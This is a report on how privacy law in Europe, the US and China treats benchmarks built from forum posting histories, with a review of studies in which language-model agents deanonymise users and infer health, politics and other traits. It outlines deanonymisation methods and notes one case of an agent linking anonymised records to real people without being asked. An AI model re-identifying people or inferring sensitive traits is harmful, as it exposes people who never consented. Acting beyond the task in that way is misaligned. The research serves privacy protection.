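The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their health, finances, interests or behaviour. Having a model label Lukas clearly fits this definition. The GDPR doesn't ban profiling in general, and its strictest rule on profiling covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Benchmarking involves no decision about Lukas, so that rule doesn't help him. He has to rely on the rules for all personal data and the stricter ones for sensitive data.

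### Who can still identify him

The SRB judgment also clarified when pseudonymised data counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, had argued that pseudonymised data remains personal for everyone. The Court of Justice of the EU disagreed, because pseudonymisation can prevent a recipient from identifying people even though the sender still can. The Court disregards a way of identifying someone if the law forbids it or if it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work.

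If an organisation gives coded data to someone who could reasonably identify the people in it, for instance by checking it against other sources, the GDPR covers both the transfer and what the recipient then does with the data.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, follows this approach in its July 2026 draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. The law firm Sidley explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) that the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. The likely answers for Lukas are below.

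| Who holds the data | Is it personal data? |
|---|---|
| The institute, with the key | Yes |
| The institute, after destroying the key | Probably, because searching for his exact words could lead to his account |
| A company that runs a model on the institute's behalf | Yes, under the draft guidelines |
| Another team that downloads the benchmark | Probably, because it can run the same search |
| Someone who sees only the models' average scores | No |

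Under the draft, a company that only processes data for the institute can't treat it as anonymous just because the company lacks the key. Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom?* explains that the test is whether the data is anonymous to the institute. This affects any team that sends comments to a commercial model, although a provider that used the comments for its own purposes would have its own responsibilities.

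Publicly released data is the hardest to defend as anonymous. The commentary *Anonymisation After SRB*, from the newsletter digidata, points out that anonymity depends on whom the data is supposed to be anonymous for, and anyone can download a public dataset. A licence that forbids re-identification helps only a little. The court gave weight to legal prohibitions, but VBB's *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026) notes that even a binding contractual ban "does not carry the same weight".

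Lukas's comments are therefore not anonymous to the institute while it keeps the key. The same applies to any team that keeps a key to handle removal requests, as the *BluePrint* team does. Destroying the key would reduce the risk to Lukas, but his comments still wouldn't be anonymous, because the institute published them word for word.

### Using his history without consent

Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Universities can often rely on a law that gives them the task of doing research in the public interest. A private institute without such a task would probably claim a legitimate interest, which has three conditions according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026):

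1. The interest is lawful, clearly stated and real.
2. The institute needs personal data to pursue it, and less intrusive methods would not work as well.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

Research, even commercial research, can easily meet the first condition, but the second is harder to meet. Language models ranked in the same order on SynthPAI's invented Reddit users as on real accounts, so an institute that only wants to know which model guesses traits best may not need Lukas's data. It has a better argument for using his data if it wants to know how much ordinary posters reveal, because invented people cannot show that and volunteers may not be typical.

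On the third condition, the EDPB says in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*, from April 2026, that researchers can often give significant weight to the benefits of research. In one example, it accepts that a private institute may collect public social media posts to study a written dialect. But researchers must also consider what people reasonably expect, and most of the public account holders in the 2016 Twitter survey did not know that researchers used tweets. Lukas would probably accept a study of his dialect more readily than a guess about his mental health.

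Legal consent is also separate from consent to take part in a study. According to the research draft, ethics rules may require people's consent even where the GDPR does not. The GDPR may also require it where ethics rules do not, so an ethics board's exemption for a benchmark does not give the institute a legal ground for using Lukas's comments.

If the institute also trained a simulator on the comments, the EDPB's July 2026 draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, which cover scraping by private organisations, would be relevant. They suggest that organisations consider synthetic data before collecting anything and exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping.

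### What counts as research

The GDPR gives researchers several advantages, but only for genuine research. The April draft lists six features of such research: a systematic method, ethical standards, results that others can check, independent and qualified researchers, the aim of adding to general knowledge, and the potential to do so. A project with all six can be presumed to be research, whoever runs it. A benchmark published with a paper would probably qualify, but a company's profiling of its own customers to plan its marketing would not, even if it used the same model.

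A later team can reuse research data without showing that its purpose is compatible with the original one, but it still needs its own legal ground. The Berlin institute's legal ground doesn't automatically cover everyone who downloads the benchmark.

Researchers can also keep data longer than others can. But under the draft, they can't store it just for research in general. They should name at least an area of research and regularly review whether they still need the data. These conditions are difficult to apply to benchmarks, which teams often release with no end date.

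Researchers must use anonymous data if it would serve their purpose, and otherwise pseudonymised data if possible. The draft accepts that they may need an identifier to follow someone over time. This need could justify giving Lukas a fixed code, but not necessarily publishing the code with his comments.

### Health and political labels

Privacy law gives extra protection to special category data, which includes information about health, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, ethnic origin, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation. The institute needs a specific exception as well as a legal ground to use this data.

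The EU Court of Justice held in August 2022 (C-184/20) that information from which someone can deduce a sensitive trait has the same protection as information that states it. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the head of a publicly funded body to declare private interests, and required officials to publish parts of the declaration online. A partner's name could reveal the sexual orientation of the person making the declaration.

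In July 2023, the court went further in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority (C-252/21), holding that the protection doesn't depend on whether the information is correct or whether the company was looking for it. A guess that Lukas is "probably depressed" is therefore health data even if he is only tired from working nights, and a guess that he "votes left" is political data even if he doesn't vote.

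Under the Meta ruling, if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the stricter rules apply to the whole set. Read literally, this would make nearly any long posting history special category data, including Lukas's 400 comments before a model has labelled them. Regulators may be less strict with researchers who filter out health remarks, but a team that deliberately infers illnesses can't claim to have collected health data by accident.

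The law makes an exception for sensitive information that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. The court has interpreted this exception narrowly, so it does not necessarily cover everything that anyone can read. In the Meta case, the court asked whether people had intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the information available to the general public. Visiting a website about an illness does not meet that test.

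A later ruling (C-446/21) came from a lawsuit by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems against Meta. While the lawsuit was under way, he mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. In October 2024 the court held that this remark did not allow Meta to use other information about his orientation that it had obtained elsewhere.

Lukas posted the comment about his diabetes himself, on a forum he knew to be open, so the exception might cover it. But under the EDPB's research draft, researchers should check that users can post publicly only after choosing the necessary settings. It's unclear whether writing a comment is enough on a forum with no private option.

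The labels are much easier to settle because Lukas never published that he was depressed or how he votes, so he can't have manifestly made either public. The Schrems ruling suggests that his openness about his diabetes would not change this.

The draft does accept one study that uses sensitive information from social media, in which psychologists examine how heavy use affects young adults. They take health data from profiles that users have actively made public. They pseudonymise the data, tell the users through the platform and let them object, whereas the Berlin institute has only pseudonymised its data.

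It could still ask Lukas for explicit consent or rely on national law. Section 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows researchers to use special category data without consent if the research requires it and their interests substantially outweigh the person's. A study of how language models expose people's illnesses might pass that test, while a general-purpose leaderboard probably would not.

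The same section is stricter about publication. Researchers may publish personal data only if the person has consented or if they cannot present findings about contemporary history without the data. Lukas's comments were already public, but the labels were not, and the institute would have great difficulty justifying their release even if it could lawfully infer them.

### Telling people and removing their data

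Researchers who get someone's personal data from another source must normally inform that person, generally within a month. They have to explain who they are, what they are doing and why, and what rights the person has. The research draft applies this duty to information that researchers generate, so the institute would have to mention the labels as well as the comments.

They don't have to contact people individually if that would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB gives three situations in which this could be true of research:

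- There are very many people to inform, and many of their contact details are out of date.
- The researchers have no reasonable way of finding current contact details.
- The data is old, for example more than ten years.

The board also says that researchers must interpret the exception narrowly and not rely on it routinely. The institute has a weak case for using it if the forum lets it send private messages to the 5,000 people. Some users will have left, and the forum may treat thousands of identical messages as spam. Those problems would keep the institute from reaching some people, but it could still try to contact the rest.

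A team that is excused from contacting people should still inform the public, for instance on a website or through organisations that represent the people concerned. For a benchmark, a notice on the forum would be more useful than one on the institute's site, which Lukas has no reason to visit.

Researchers also don't have to tell people about a study if doing so would ruin it. The draft gives the example of research on suspected child abuse, where the suspects would inevitably object. Lukas wrote his comments long before the benchmark existed, so telling him about it can't change them. Some people would ask to be removed, but a benchmark of 5,000 people could lose quite a few and still work.

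The institute also cannot avoid the duty to inform people by arguing that other teams have no key. In the SRB case, the court judged that duty from the perspective of the organisation collecting the data. The case involved comments people had submitted directly, but the same reasoning seems to apply to comments copied from a forum.

If the institute relies on legitimate interest, Lukas can object for reasons related to his particular situation. He might explain that colleagues know his username, or that a rare illness makes him recognisable. To refuse, the institute would have to show that it strictly needs his data for research in the public interest, which would be difficult when he is one of 5,000 people.

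Lukas can also ask the institute to erase his data. Researchers may refuse if erasure would make their work impossible or seriously impair it, which is more likely in a small study where every participant matters. The draft also allows researchers to refuse if they are still working on a study of trends over time. Removing Lukas's data from a finished benchmark would slightly change the test, but the institute could deal with this by numbering its versions, as the University of Maryland did with its suicide-risk dataset.

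Because the institute published the data, the GDPR would also require it to take reasonable steps to tell others who hold copies that he wants them erased. The institute may not be able to find every copy.

Under current European law, the institute could probably use Lukas's ordinary comments in a well-protected study without asking him. It would need a much stronger justification to infer his health and politics, and it almost certainly could not publish the resulting labels without his consent. The institute should also have told him about the project, either directly or through a public notice.

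### Changes under discussion in Europe

Some of this guidance may change. The EDPB finished its legitimate-interest guidelines on 10 November 2026, but issued those on research, anonymisation and scraping as drafts for public consultation. The drafts are a good indication of regulators' views, but courts don't have to follow them, even once they are final.

The Digital Omnibus could change the GDPR itself. The European Commission proposed this package of amendments on 19 November 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Revisions to GDPR and Other Digital Rules*. The proposal included a new definition of personal data, meant to reflect the SRB judgment. In February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS objected that the new wording would go further than the court had and significantly narrow the definition, according to LexisNexis' *EDPB and EDPS publish joint opinion opposing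 Digital Omnibus personal data changes* (2026). By 20 February, a leaked draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, had dropped the change, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026).

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. It would keep the current definition of personal data and add wording on pseudonymisation (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Lukas's comments would therefore probably remain personal data.

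The position would also make it easier to train AI on personal data, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The privacy group noyb calls this "digital expropriation" in a statement on the vote. The change might help a team that trains a simulator on people's comments more than a team that only tests existing models.

Benchmark builders also have an interest in how the Omnibus defines scientific research. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, notes that this would be the GDPR's first such definition. In late November, Science Europe argued in its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* that the definition should depend on how research is done, not on whether it is likely to lead to innovation. Under that approach, a benchmark with careful methods could qualify even if nobody expected it to lead to a product.

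The proposal is not yet law. Two committees in the European Parliament share responsibility for it, and members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Science Europe was still preparing for negotiations between Parliament and the Council when it published its statement.

### United States state laws

A team in the United States might still have to follow the GDPR when it uses Lukas's comments. The law can apply to organisations outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people inside it, and it treats online tracking followed by profiling as a sign of monitoring. It is less certain whether copying old comments once counts as monitoring.

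State privacy laws generally protect only the state's own residents, so they would not help Lukas in Leipzig. If he lived in Virginia, his comments would probably fall outside the state's Consumer Data Protection Act, which does not count information as personal data if a company reasonably believes the person made it available to the general public and did not restrict the audience. Many other states have a similar exemption. Virginia's is broader than Europe's exception for public information, which lifts only the extra protection for sensitive data.

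The law's treatment of the labels is less clear, because Lukas never made them public. His lawyer could argue that "probably depressed" is new information and that the company needed his consent to use health data. But Virginia's list of sensitive data refers to a health "diagnosis", which may not cover a model's guess, and it does not include political opinions. The act also exempts universities and non-profit organisations, so it would place few limits on an academic benchmark in Virginia. There is also a federal exemption for research on public information.

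The California Consumer Privacy Act excludes information that people have made public, but its definition of personal information includes inferences used to create a profile of someone's characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. In March 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that a company must disclose such inferences to people who ask for them, even if it drew them from public sources.

That opinion does not bind courts. It also predates 2023, when the state expanded its exemption for government records to include information that people make public themselves. The opinion's reasoning still seems to apply to a profile based on forum comments, because the exemption covers what the person published, not what a company inferred from it.

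If Lukas lived in California and a large AI company had built the benchmark, he could probably find out that the company had labelled him as depressed and left-wing. Getting the labels deleted would be harder, because the general right to deletion covers only information that a company collected from the person. California's privacy act applies to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of more than about $26 million. It would not apply to a university, so it would give Lukas no right to see the same labels if a university had built the benchmark.

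### China's law on disclosed information

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, covers the handling of personal information within China. It would apply if a laboratory in Shanghai built the benchmark, even though Lukas lives in Germany. Like the GDPR, it excludes anonymised information but covers coded information that someone can still link to a person.

The law has no general ground like Europe's legitimate interest, but it allows organisations to use information without consent if people have disclosed it themselves and the use stays within a "reasonable scope". People can expressly refuse, and an organisation must get their consent if the use would have a major impact on their rights and interests.

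The law doesn't define a reasonable scope for research, and it has no general research exemption. Predicting topic tags, as StreamProfileBench does with posts from Chinese platforms, would be easier to defend than labelling people's illnesses, because someone who posts about football can reasonably expect others to notice that interest.

The law lists health information as sensitive personal information. An organisation that relies on consent to use such information must get that consent separately from any other agreement. The laboratory could try to argue that Lukas had disclosed his diabetes, but he had not disclosed depression, so it would probably need his separate consent for the depression label. Political opinions are not on the list, but the list only gives examples. The law also protects other information whose leak or misuse could easily harm someone's dignity or safety. A label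 about politics could qualify, particularly for someone living in China.

If Lukas refused to let the Shanghai laboratory use his comments, it could no longer rely on the rule for disclosed information. Unlike in Europe, he would not have to give reasons connected with his situation. But he would first have to find out that the laboratory had his comments.

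## Whether histories without names can be traced to people

European privacy law treats a nameless posting history as personal data if someone could identify its author without disproportionate time, money and work. The effort required used to protect most forum users, because tracing one could take a skilled investigator hours. Experiments published in 2026 show that language models can sometimes do it in minutes for a few dollars.

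### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006, Netflix released about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations, and publicly said it had removed all identifying information. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, calculated how much an outsider would need to know to pick out one subscriber. Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with more accurate dates were enough for 68%.

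These percentages measure how distinctive the records were. To identify a person, an outsider must learn some of that person's ratings. Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the data with public ratings by a few dozen users of the film site IMDb and found two very strong matches, though they could not confirm them. One of the matched records included opinions on political and religious films that the person had not rated publicly.

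Specialists designed the 2008 method. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave general-purpose AI agents the same kind of task with only plain instructions. Given two slightly inaccurate ratings and a pool of 1,000 subscribers, an agent using GPT-5 picked the right person 79% of the time, compared with 56 to 60% for the older method and 53% for an agent using Claude 4.5.

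### From forum comments to a name

Comments are harder to compare than ratings because they don't come in a table. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could overcome this difficulty. Because the team, mostly from ETH Zurich, couldn't check the identity of anyone who had hidden it successfully, it began with people who hadn't hidden theirs at all.

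The researchers collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own pages on LinkedIn, a site for professional profiles. They condensed each person's posts into a description and took out names, web addresses and account handles, but left in details such as interests and universities. An AI agent with web access then either named someone or gave no answer. It named the right person 226 times and the wrong person 25 times, and gave no answer 86 times. (The published figures leave one user unaccounted for.)

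Two measures describe this result. Recall is the share of findable people whom the agent found, and precision is the share of its answers that were right:

recall = 226 / 338 = 67%

precision = 226 / (226 + 25) = 90%

Recall is the more relevant measure for a forum user who worries about being found, while precision matters more to someone deciding whether to believe a name they have received. An agent can usually raise its precision by answering only when it is most confident, but it will then find fewer people.

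The agent did less well with two small groups of Reddit users. One group posted about academic subjects under usernames that revealed their real names, and the other had shared their LinkedIn pages to get advice on their CVs. The researchers again removed the direct identifiers first.

| Group | People | Right | Wrong | No answer | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 67% | 90% |
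| Reddit academics | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit career advice | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 25% | 90% |

The 52% comes from only 25 academics, so its margin of error is about 20 points either way. Lermen and colleagues think the career group was harder because many of its members discussed software jobs in general terms, without mentioning an employer or a project. If so, how easily someone can be identified depends a great deal on what they write about, and an average for Reddit users would be a poor guide to any one person's risk.

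### Matching accounts in a fixed pool

Web searches are hard to study because nobody outside the search company knows how much the search engine contributed to the result. Lermen and colleagues therefore ran larger tests in which models had to find the matching account in a fixed pool. In one, they matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts. In the other two, they split Reddit users' histories in half and tried to match the halves.

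| Test | People to match | Pool | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 987 | about 89,000 | 54% | 45% |
| Earlier and later Reddit comments, a year apart | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67% | 38% |
| Film comments in different Reddit forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

An adapted version of the Netflix method identified almost nobody at these levels of precision. The film test was the hardest because the models had only people's opinions of films to work with. Even there, recall at 90% precision rose from 3% for people who had mentioned one film in both halves to 48% for people who had mentioned ten or more, because each extra remark gave the models more to match.

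### Why real accounts are harder to trace

People who link their accounts probably care less about anonymity than most, and leave more clues to their identity. The authors say their edited Hacker News profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Two halves of one posting history also resemble each other more than someone's main account resembles a secret one. The recall figures are therefore probably too high for ordinary users.

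Lermen and colleagues expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over better to other people, because they see no reason for a careful attacker to guess wrongly about them more often. But every user in their Hacker News test had a LinkedIn page, so there was always a right answer to find. Many forum users have no public page that matches their comments, so any name an agent gives for them is wrong.

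The paper has a formula for this. Let π be the chance that the person is in the pool at all:

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + π*W* + (1 − π)*F*)

Here *R* is recall, *W* is the share of people in the pool whom the attacker matches to someone else, and *F* is the share of people outside the pool whom the attacker matches to someone. Suppose *R* is 60% and both *W* and *F* are 5%. With these rates fixed, precision, the share of the attacker's matches that are correct, is 92% if everyone is in the pool, 55% if one person in ten is, and 11% if one in a hundred is.

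An attacker can limit false matches by answering only in the clearest cases. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, an attacker could still correctly identify about 9% of the people who had one, with 90% of the proposed matches being correct. This would require no more than about one false match per million people without a match. The team tested 5,000 people without a match, far too few to establish such a low error rate, and acknowledges that its estimates vary a lot when matches are rare.

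A larger pool also makes matching harder because it contains more people who resemble the target. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Each tenfold increase in candidates lowered recall by about nine percentage points. If that trend continued, recall would be about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million, but nobody has tested pools of that size.

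A benchmark can reduce the number of people an attacker has to consider. Anyone who reads Humanual's documentation knows that its Reddit users each commented on one of 992 stories in a single forum. Someone who suspects that a colleague or former partner is in the data needs to check only one candidate.

### Volunteers whose interviews had been redacted

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked professionals how they used AI at work. The participants had consented, and the company had redacted some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, looked at the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. An AI agent with web search matched six of these interviews to particular publications. Some of the publications were theses, which have a single author, whereas a paper with several authors only narrows the search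 to that group.

Lermen and colleagues later tried their agent on 33 of the scientists and judged that it had identified nine correctly and two wrongly. It refused or found nobody for the other 22. With no answer key, the researchers judged the matches by comparing each interview with the person's public record. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. The lower rate is unsurprising because most participants were not scientists with publications to find.

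Li told Anthropic about the first matches the day after the release. The company replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published and had been advised to leave out identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had told participants from the general workforce that their answers would not be "personally attributed" to them. The interviewer had also asked the scientists to describe a recent project from first idea to final result, which is hard to do without giving identifying details. These volunteers had far more say than the people in Humanual, but they may not have understood the risk.

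Wen and Li also tested how much redaction helps. They generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so they knew whom each interview described. At least one of 12 model set-ups had identified the person in 143 of these interviews, and Wen and Li masked the names in those with Presidio, the tool the *BluePrint* team used. At least one set-up still identified the person in 85% of the masked interviews. The remaining clues were ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a length of time.

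The 85% rate cannot be applied to ordinary posters, because these people had publicised themselves and the sample excluded interviews in which no model had identified the person. Still, it shows that masking names often fails to protect people when the rest of the text is distinctive. Replacing true details with false ones worked better, cutting the average identification rate from 75% to 34%. But a benchmark that did this would no longer test what models infer from people's real remarks.

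### Searching for the words themselves

A search engine can be enough to trace a comment published without a username. *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research* (Reagle, 2022) examined 22 research reports whose authors had tried to disguise the Reddit users they quoted. Three used exact quotations without usernames. Reagle found sources for all three, locating 38 of the 41 quoted passages with ordinary searches. He also found at least one source in 11 of the 19 reports whose authors claimed to have reworded their quotations.

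Rewording often failed to hide a quotation's source because the changes were slight. One team had added a single adjective to a 20-word passage, and another had changed only the punctuation. Naming the forum or the year also made the source easier to find. The methods that worked included rephrasing thoroughly and drawing quotations from a dozen or more forums. One team had searched for its own reworded passages before publishing, and Reagle found the sources of none of its eight passages.

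Reagle did not go on to identify anyone by name. But whoever finds a post can usually open the account's whole history, and someone who uses a pseudonym can still be harassed, or have to give up that name after using it for years.

### Recognising an author from one comment

Rewording protects people less well against the newest models. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models single Reddit comments, without web access or a list of candidates. The comments were newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorised them. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, gave the right username for 31% of 1,258 comments.

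Success in naming a comment's writer depended heavily on how much that person had posted in the forum over the previous year. Fable named the writer for 2% of comments by people who had posted nothing there, 13% by people with up to 50 posts, and 69% by people with more than 500. It did best in programming forums. Desai and colleagues think the models recognise people whose writing appeared often in their training data, and found that a model's rating of its familiarity with a username predicted whether it would name the person.

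When another model rewrote the comments to hide each writer's style, the success rate of an older model, Claude Opus 5.5, at identifying people fell from 17% to 10%, but many of the people it had recognised were still recognisable.

Publishing simulated comments instead of real ones may not be safe either. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of 565 accounts, given only the username and the forum. The model traced at least one imitation back to the right account for 74 of the 166 accounts that it knew well and had already recognised from real comments. Because the same model wrote the imitations and traced them, it is unclear whether a different model or a human reader would do the same.

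A username may not lead to the real name of someone who posts under a pseudonym and never mentions their job or town. For other people, the username gives an agent the full posting history needed to look for their name.

### What benchmark builders can promise

None of these experiments tried to trace the people in a user-modelling benchmark, so nobody knows how many an attacker could find. Humanual uses at most 20 comments to build a profile, whereas the people in the split-history test had each written at least 200. Many comments about a stranger's family quarrel probably contain nothing distinctive about their author. But if an attacker could identify even 1% of the 21,000 people in Humanual who had posted publicly, that would be about 210 people.

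Removing the post IDs from Humanual would stop some casual curiosity but not someone willing to search for a sentence.

Keeping a person's comments together makes them easier to identify. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) cites an experiment on Reddit in which a program's top eight guesses included the real author 2% of the time when it had one comment and 93% of the time when it had 16. This supports *BluePrint*'s practice of giving people a new code in every thread. The new codes protect frequent posters least, because a model may recognise them from a single comment, and benchmark builders tend to choose such people.

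Someone might also identify a person without meaning to. Ko and colleagues set up test cases in which an agent had to analyse anonymised records alongside another source. Claude 4.5 linked the records to the right individual in 16 of 20 cases without being asked to. A licence that forbids re-identification does little to prevent this, because a researcher may break it unintentionally.

The risk of identification will probably grow after a benchmark is released. Fable recognised nearly twice as many Reddit comments as Opus 5.5, which came out less than two months earlier. New public information also increases the risk. Li points out that a scientist who described unpublished work could become identifiable once that work is published.

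These findings also weaken the legal argument that such data is anonymous. The agent in the Hacker News test cost $1 to $4 per person, which is hard to call a disproportionate effort. But it failed to find three quarters of the career group, so these findings don't show that every nameless history is identifiable.

Lermen and colleagues decided not to release their processed data or code. They say the data consists of real people's profiles, which should not circulate as research material even though they were public at the time. Humanual contains similar material and was published. The unreleased ETH data was designed around known identities and would be more dangerous if misused. But the reason given for withholding it applies to any collection of real profiles, and a benchmark that adds inferred values and interests to each profile gives an attacker more information.

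Withholding the data makes it harder for others to check the results. Wen and Li also kept their interviews private and are designing a service that would run other teams' tests under controlled access. A user-modelling benchmark could use the same arrangement.

Lermen and colleagues suggest that researchers check whether AI agents can identify people in a dataset before releasing it. This raises an ethical problem, since a successful attempt exposes someone who never agreed to the check. The team avoided this on Hacker News and Reddit by not testing truly pseudonymous accounts. Benchmark builders could instead recruit volunteers who post in the same forums about as often as the people in the dataset, de-identify their histories in the same way, and report how many volunteers an agent identifies.

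## What harm comes from inferring traits of real people

A language model can infer a good deal about someone from their posting history without identifying them. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested this on PersonalReddit, a set of 520 randomly chosen Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. In an example modelled on the data, someone complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 correctly places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers often have to make one.

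The researchers read the profiles and labelled eight traits wherever they could: age, sex, income, education, occupation, location, place of birth and relationship status. This took about 112 hours. Nine models then guessed the same traits from the comments. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Its first guess matched 98% of the sex labels but only 63% of the income labels. The team estimated that a model cost a hundredth as much as a human reader and took less than a hundredth of the time.

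Staab and colleagues withheld the profiles and labels because they contained personal data. They released their code, their prompts and 525 invented examples.

### Who decides whether a guess is right

The 85.5% is how often GPT-4's guesses matched the researchers' labels, which isn't quite the same as how often they were right. Some people had stated the trait outright, so those labels are probably correct. For others, the researchers inferred it from hints, sometimes with the help of a search engine or the name of the forum. They scored GPT-4 only against labels they were at least "quite certain" about, which excluded about 10%. If someone's comments led both the researchers and the model to the same wrong answer, the test counted that answer as correct.

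Du and colleagues built AutoProfiler, a system that looks for any personal trait instead of working from a fixed list. Using GPT-4, it inferred an average of 86 traits for each of 250 very active Reddit users. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 inferences and agreed with every one that the system had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence. Their check shows that the comments supported these inferences, but only the users could have confirmed that they were true.

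Some newer tests use people's own descriptions of themselves. Khan and colleagues took age and sex from flair, a short label that Reddit users can display beside their names. Their GraphProfiler system got 81% of ages and 88% of sexes right. In *Social-HUMINT* (October 2026), Casoria and Romano asked 14 participants to rate what a system had inferred about them from their public data, and the average score was 4.73 out of 5. People who volunteer for such a study may be unusually easy to profile, but the result suggests that high accuracy reflects more than agreement among strangers.

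Other traits are much harder to infer. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred personality from Facebook posts. The models' scores correlated with people's own questionnaire answers at only 0.29 to 0.33, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation in those answers. Newer models may do better, but a benchmark's average accuracy is still a poor guide to accuracy on any particular trait.

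### Exposure of sensitive facts

Some harms from inferring traits have happened to people outside any experiment, researchers have produced others only under test conditions, and a few are supported only by argument.

In one documented case, AI search tools compiled information about students without permission. Chen and colleagues analysed reactions to the case on a post with 2,159 comments, and they report a widespread sense of helplessness, as well as distress and doxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them). The case is weaker evidence about inferences from pseudonymous comments because these students were named and much of the information was already public.

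The evidence of harm to pseudonymous users comes from experiments. Du and colleagues classed 56% of the traits that AutoProfiler inferred as sensitive, including health problems and family matters. They also found that people who revealed the most sensitive information tended to give the fewest identifying details. Many users may be protecting themselves this way, which fails if a model can fill in those details. The team searched LinkedIn for the ten most identifiable users and narrowed the results to a single person for one of them, whose profile also mentioned a past family trauma.

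There appears to be no documented case of a user-modelling benchmark exposing someone in this way. If it happened, the person might never learn where the information came from, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of exposure, because it counts a correct guess about a hobby as equal to a correct guess about a home address. Peng and colleagues therefore developed a Privacy Exposure Score:

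PES = Σ(*g* × *s*) / Σ*s*

Here *g* runs from 0 for a wrong guess to 1 for the most specific correct one, and *s* is the trait's sensitivity, from 1 to 5. Suppose someone's posts reveal a hobby (sensitivity 1) and an address (sensitivity 5). A model that gets only one of them right has an accuracy of 50% either way, but it scores 1/6, or 17%, for the hobby and 5/6, or 83%, for the exact address.

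### False labels

In experiments, models have produced false labels, and the problem is worst for rare traits. Suppose 1% of 10,000 people have an illness, and a model flags 90% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 90 people who have the illness and 495 who don't, so about 85% of the flagged people would be falsely labeled.

| | Have the illness | Don't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
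| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, or about 15%. The model classifies about 95% of all 10,000 people correctly, but a model that never flagged anyone would classify 99% correctly. If half the people had the trait and the error rates stayed the same, about 95% of the flags would be right.

Testing on PersonalReddit can't reveal this problem, because none of its eight traits is an illness and the researchers scored a model only on traits they had been able to label. A good result on PersonalReddit is therefore no reason to trust a model that searches thousands of histories for signs of depression.

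Models also invent details when they know little about a person. In *The Personalization Mirage* (August 2026), Sun, Zhang and Sheng gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users. The models then did six tasks for each user, such as choosing a birthday gift or writing a dating profile. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, checked 143,616 claims about the users and judged that between 35% and 49% of each model's claims went beyond the evidence. A human checked 400 of the claims and agreed with Claude on 95%.

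The rate depended on the task, ranging from 27% to 59%, with the 59% coming when models had to describe the user's apartment. These rates don't apply to profiles in general, because some of the tasks practically encourage models to make up details and a posting history usually contains more than three facts. But Humanual has only about four comments from each YouTube user, which may not give a model much more information than three facts would.

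Asking models to rate their own confidence is an unreliable safeguard. In the study by Sun and colleagues, models that reported fewer unsupported claims in their own output tended to make more of them, although the pattern is tentative because the study covered only 12 models. AutoProfiler's confidence scores worked better, but it gave 98% of its inferences a 4 or 5, so the scores screened out very few.

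The harm from a false label depends on who sees it and what they do with it. If a named person's profile wrongly suggests an illness and an employer or relative sees it, the person profiled may have to show that they never had it.

### Stereotyped guesses

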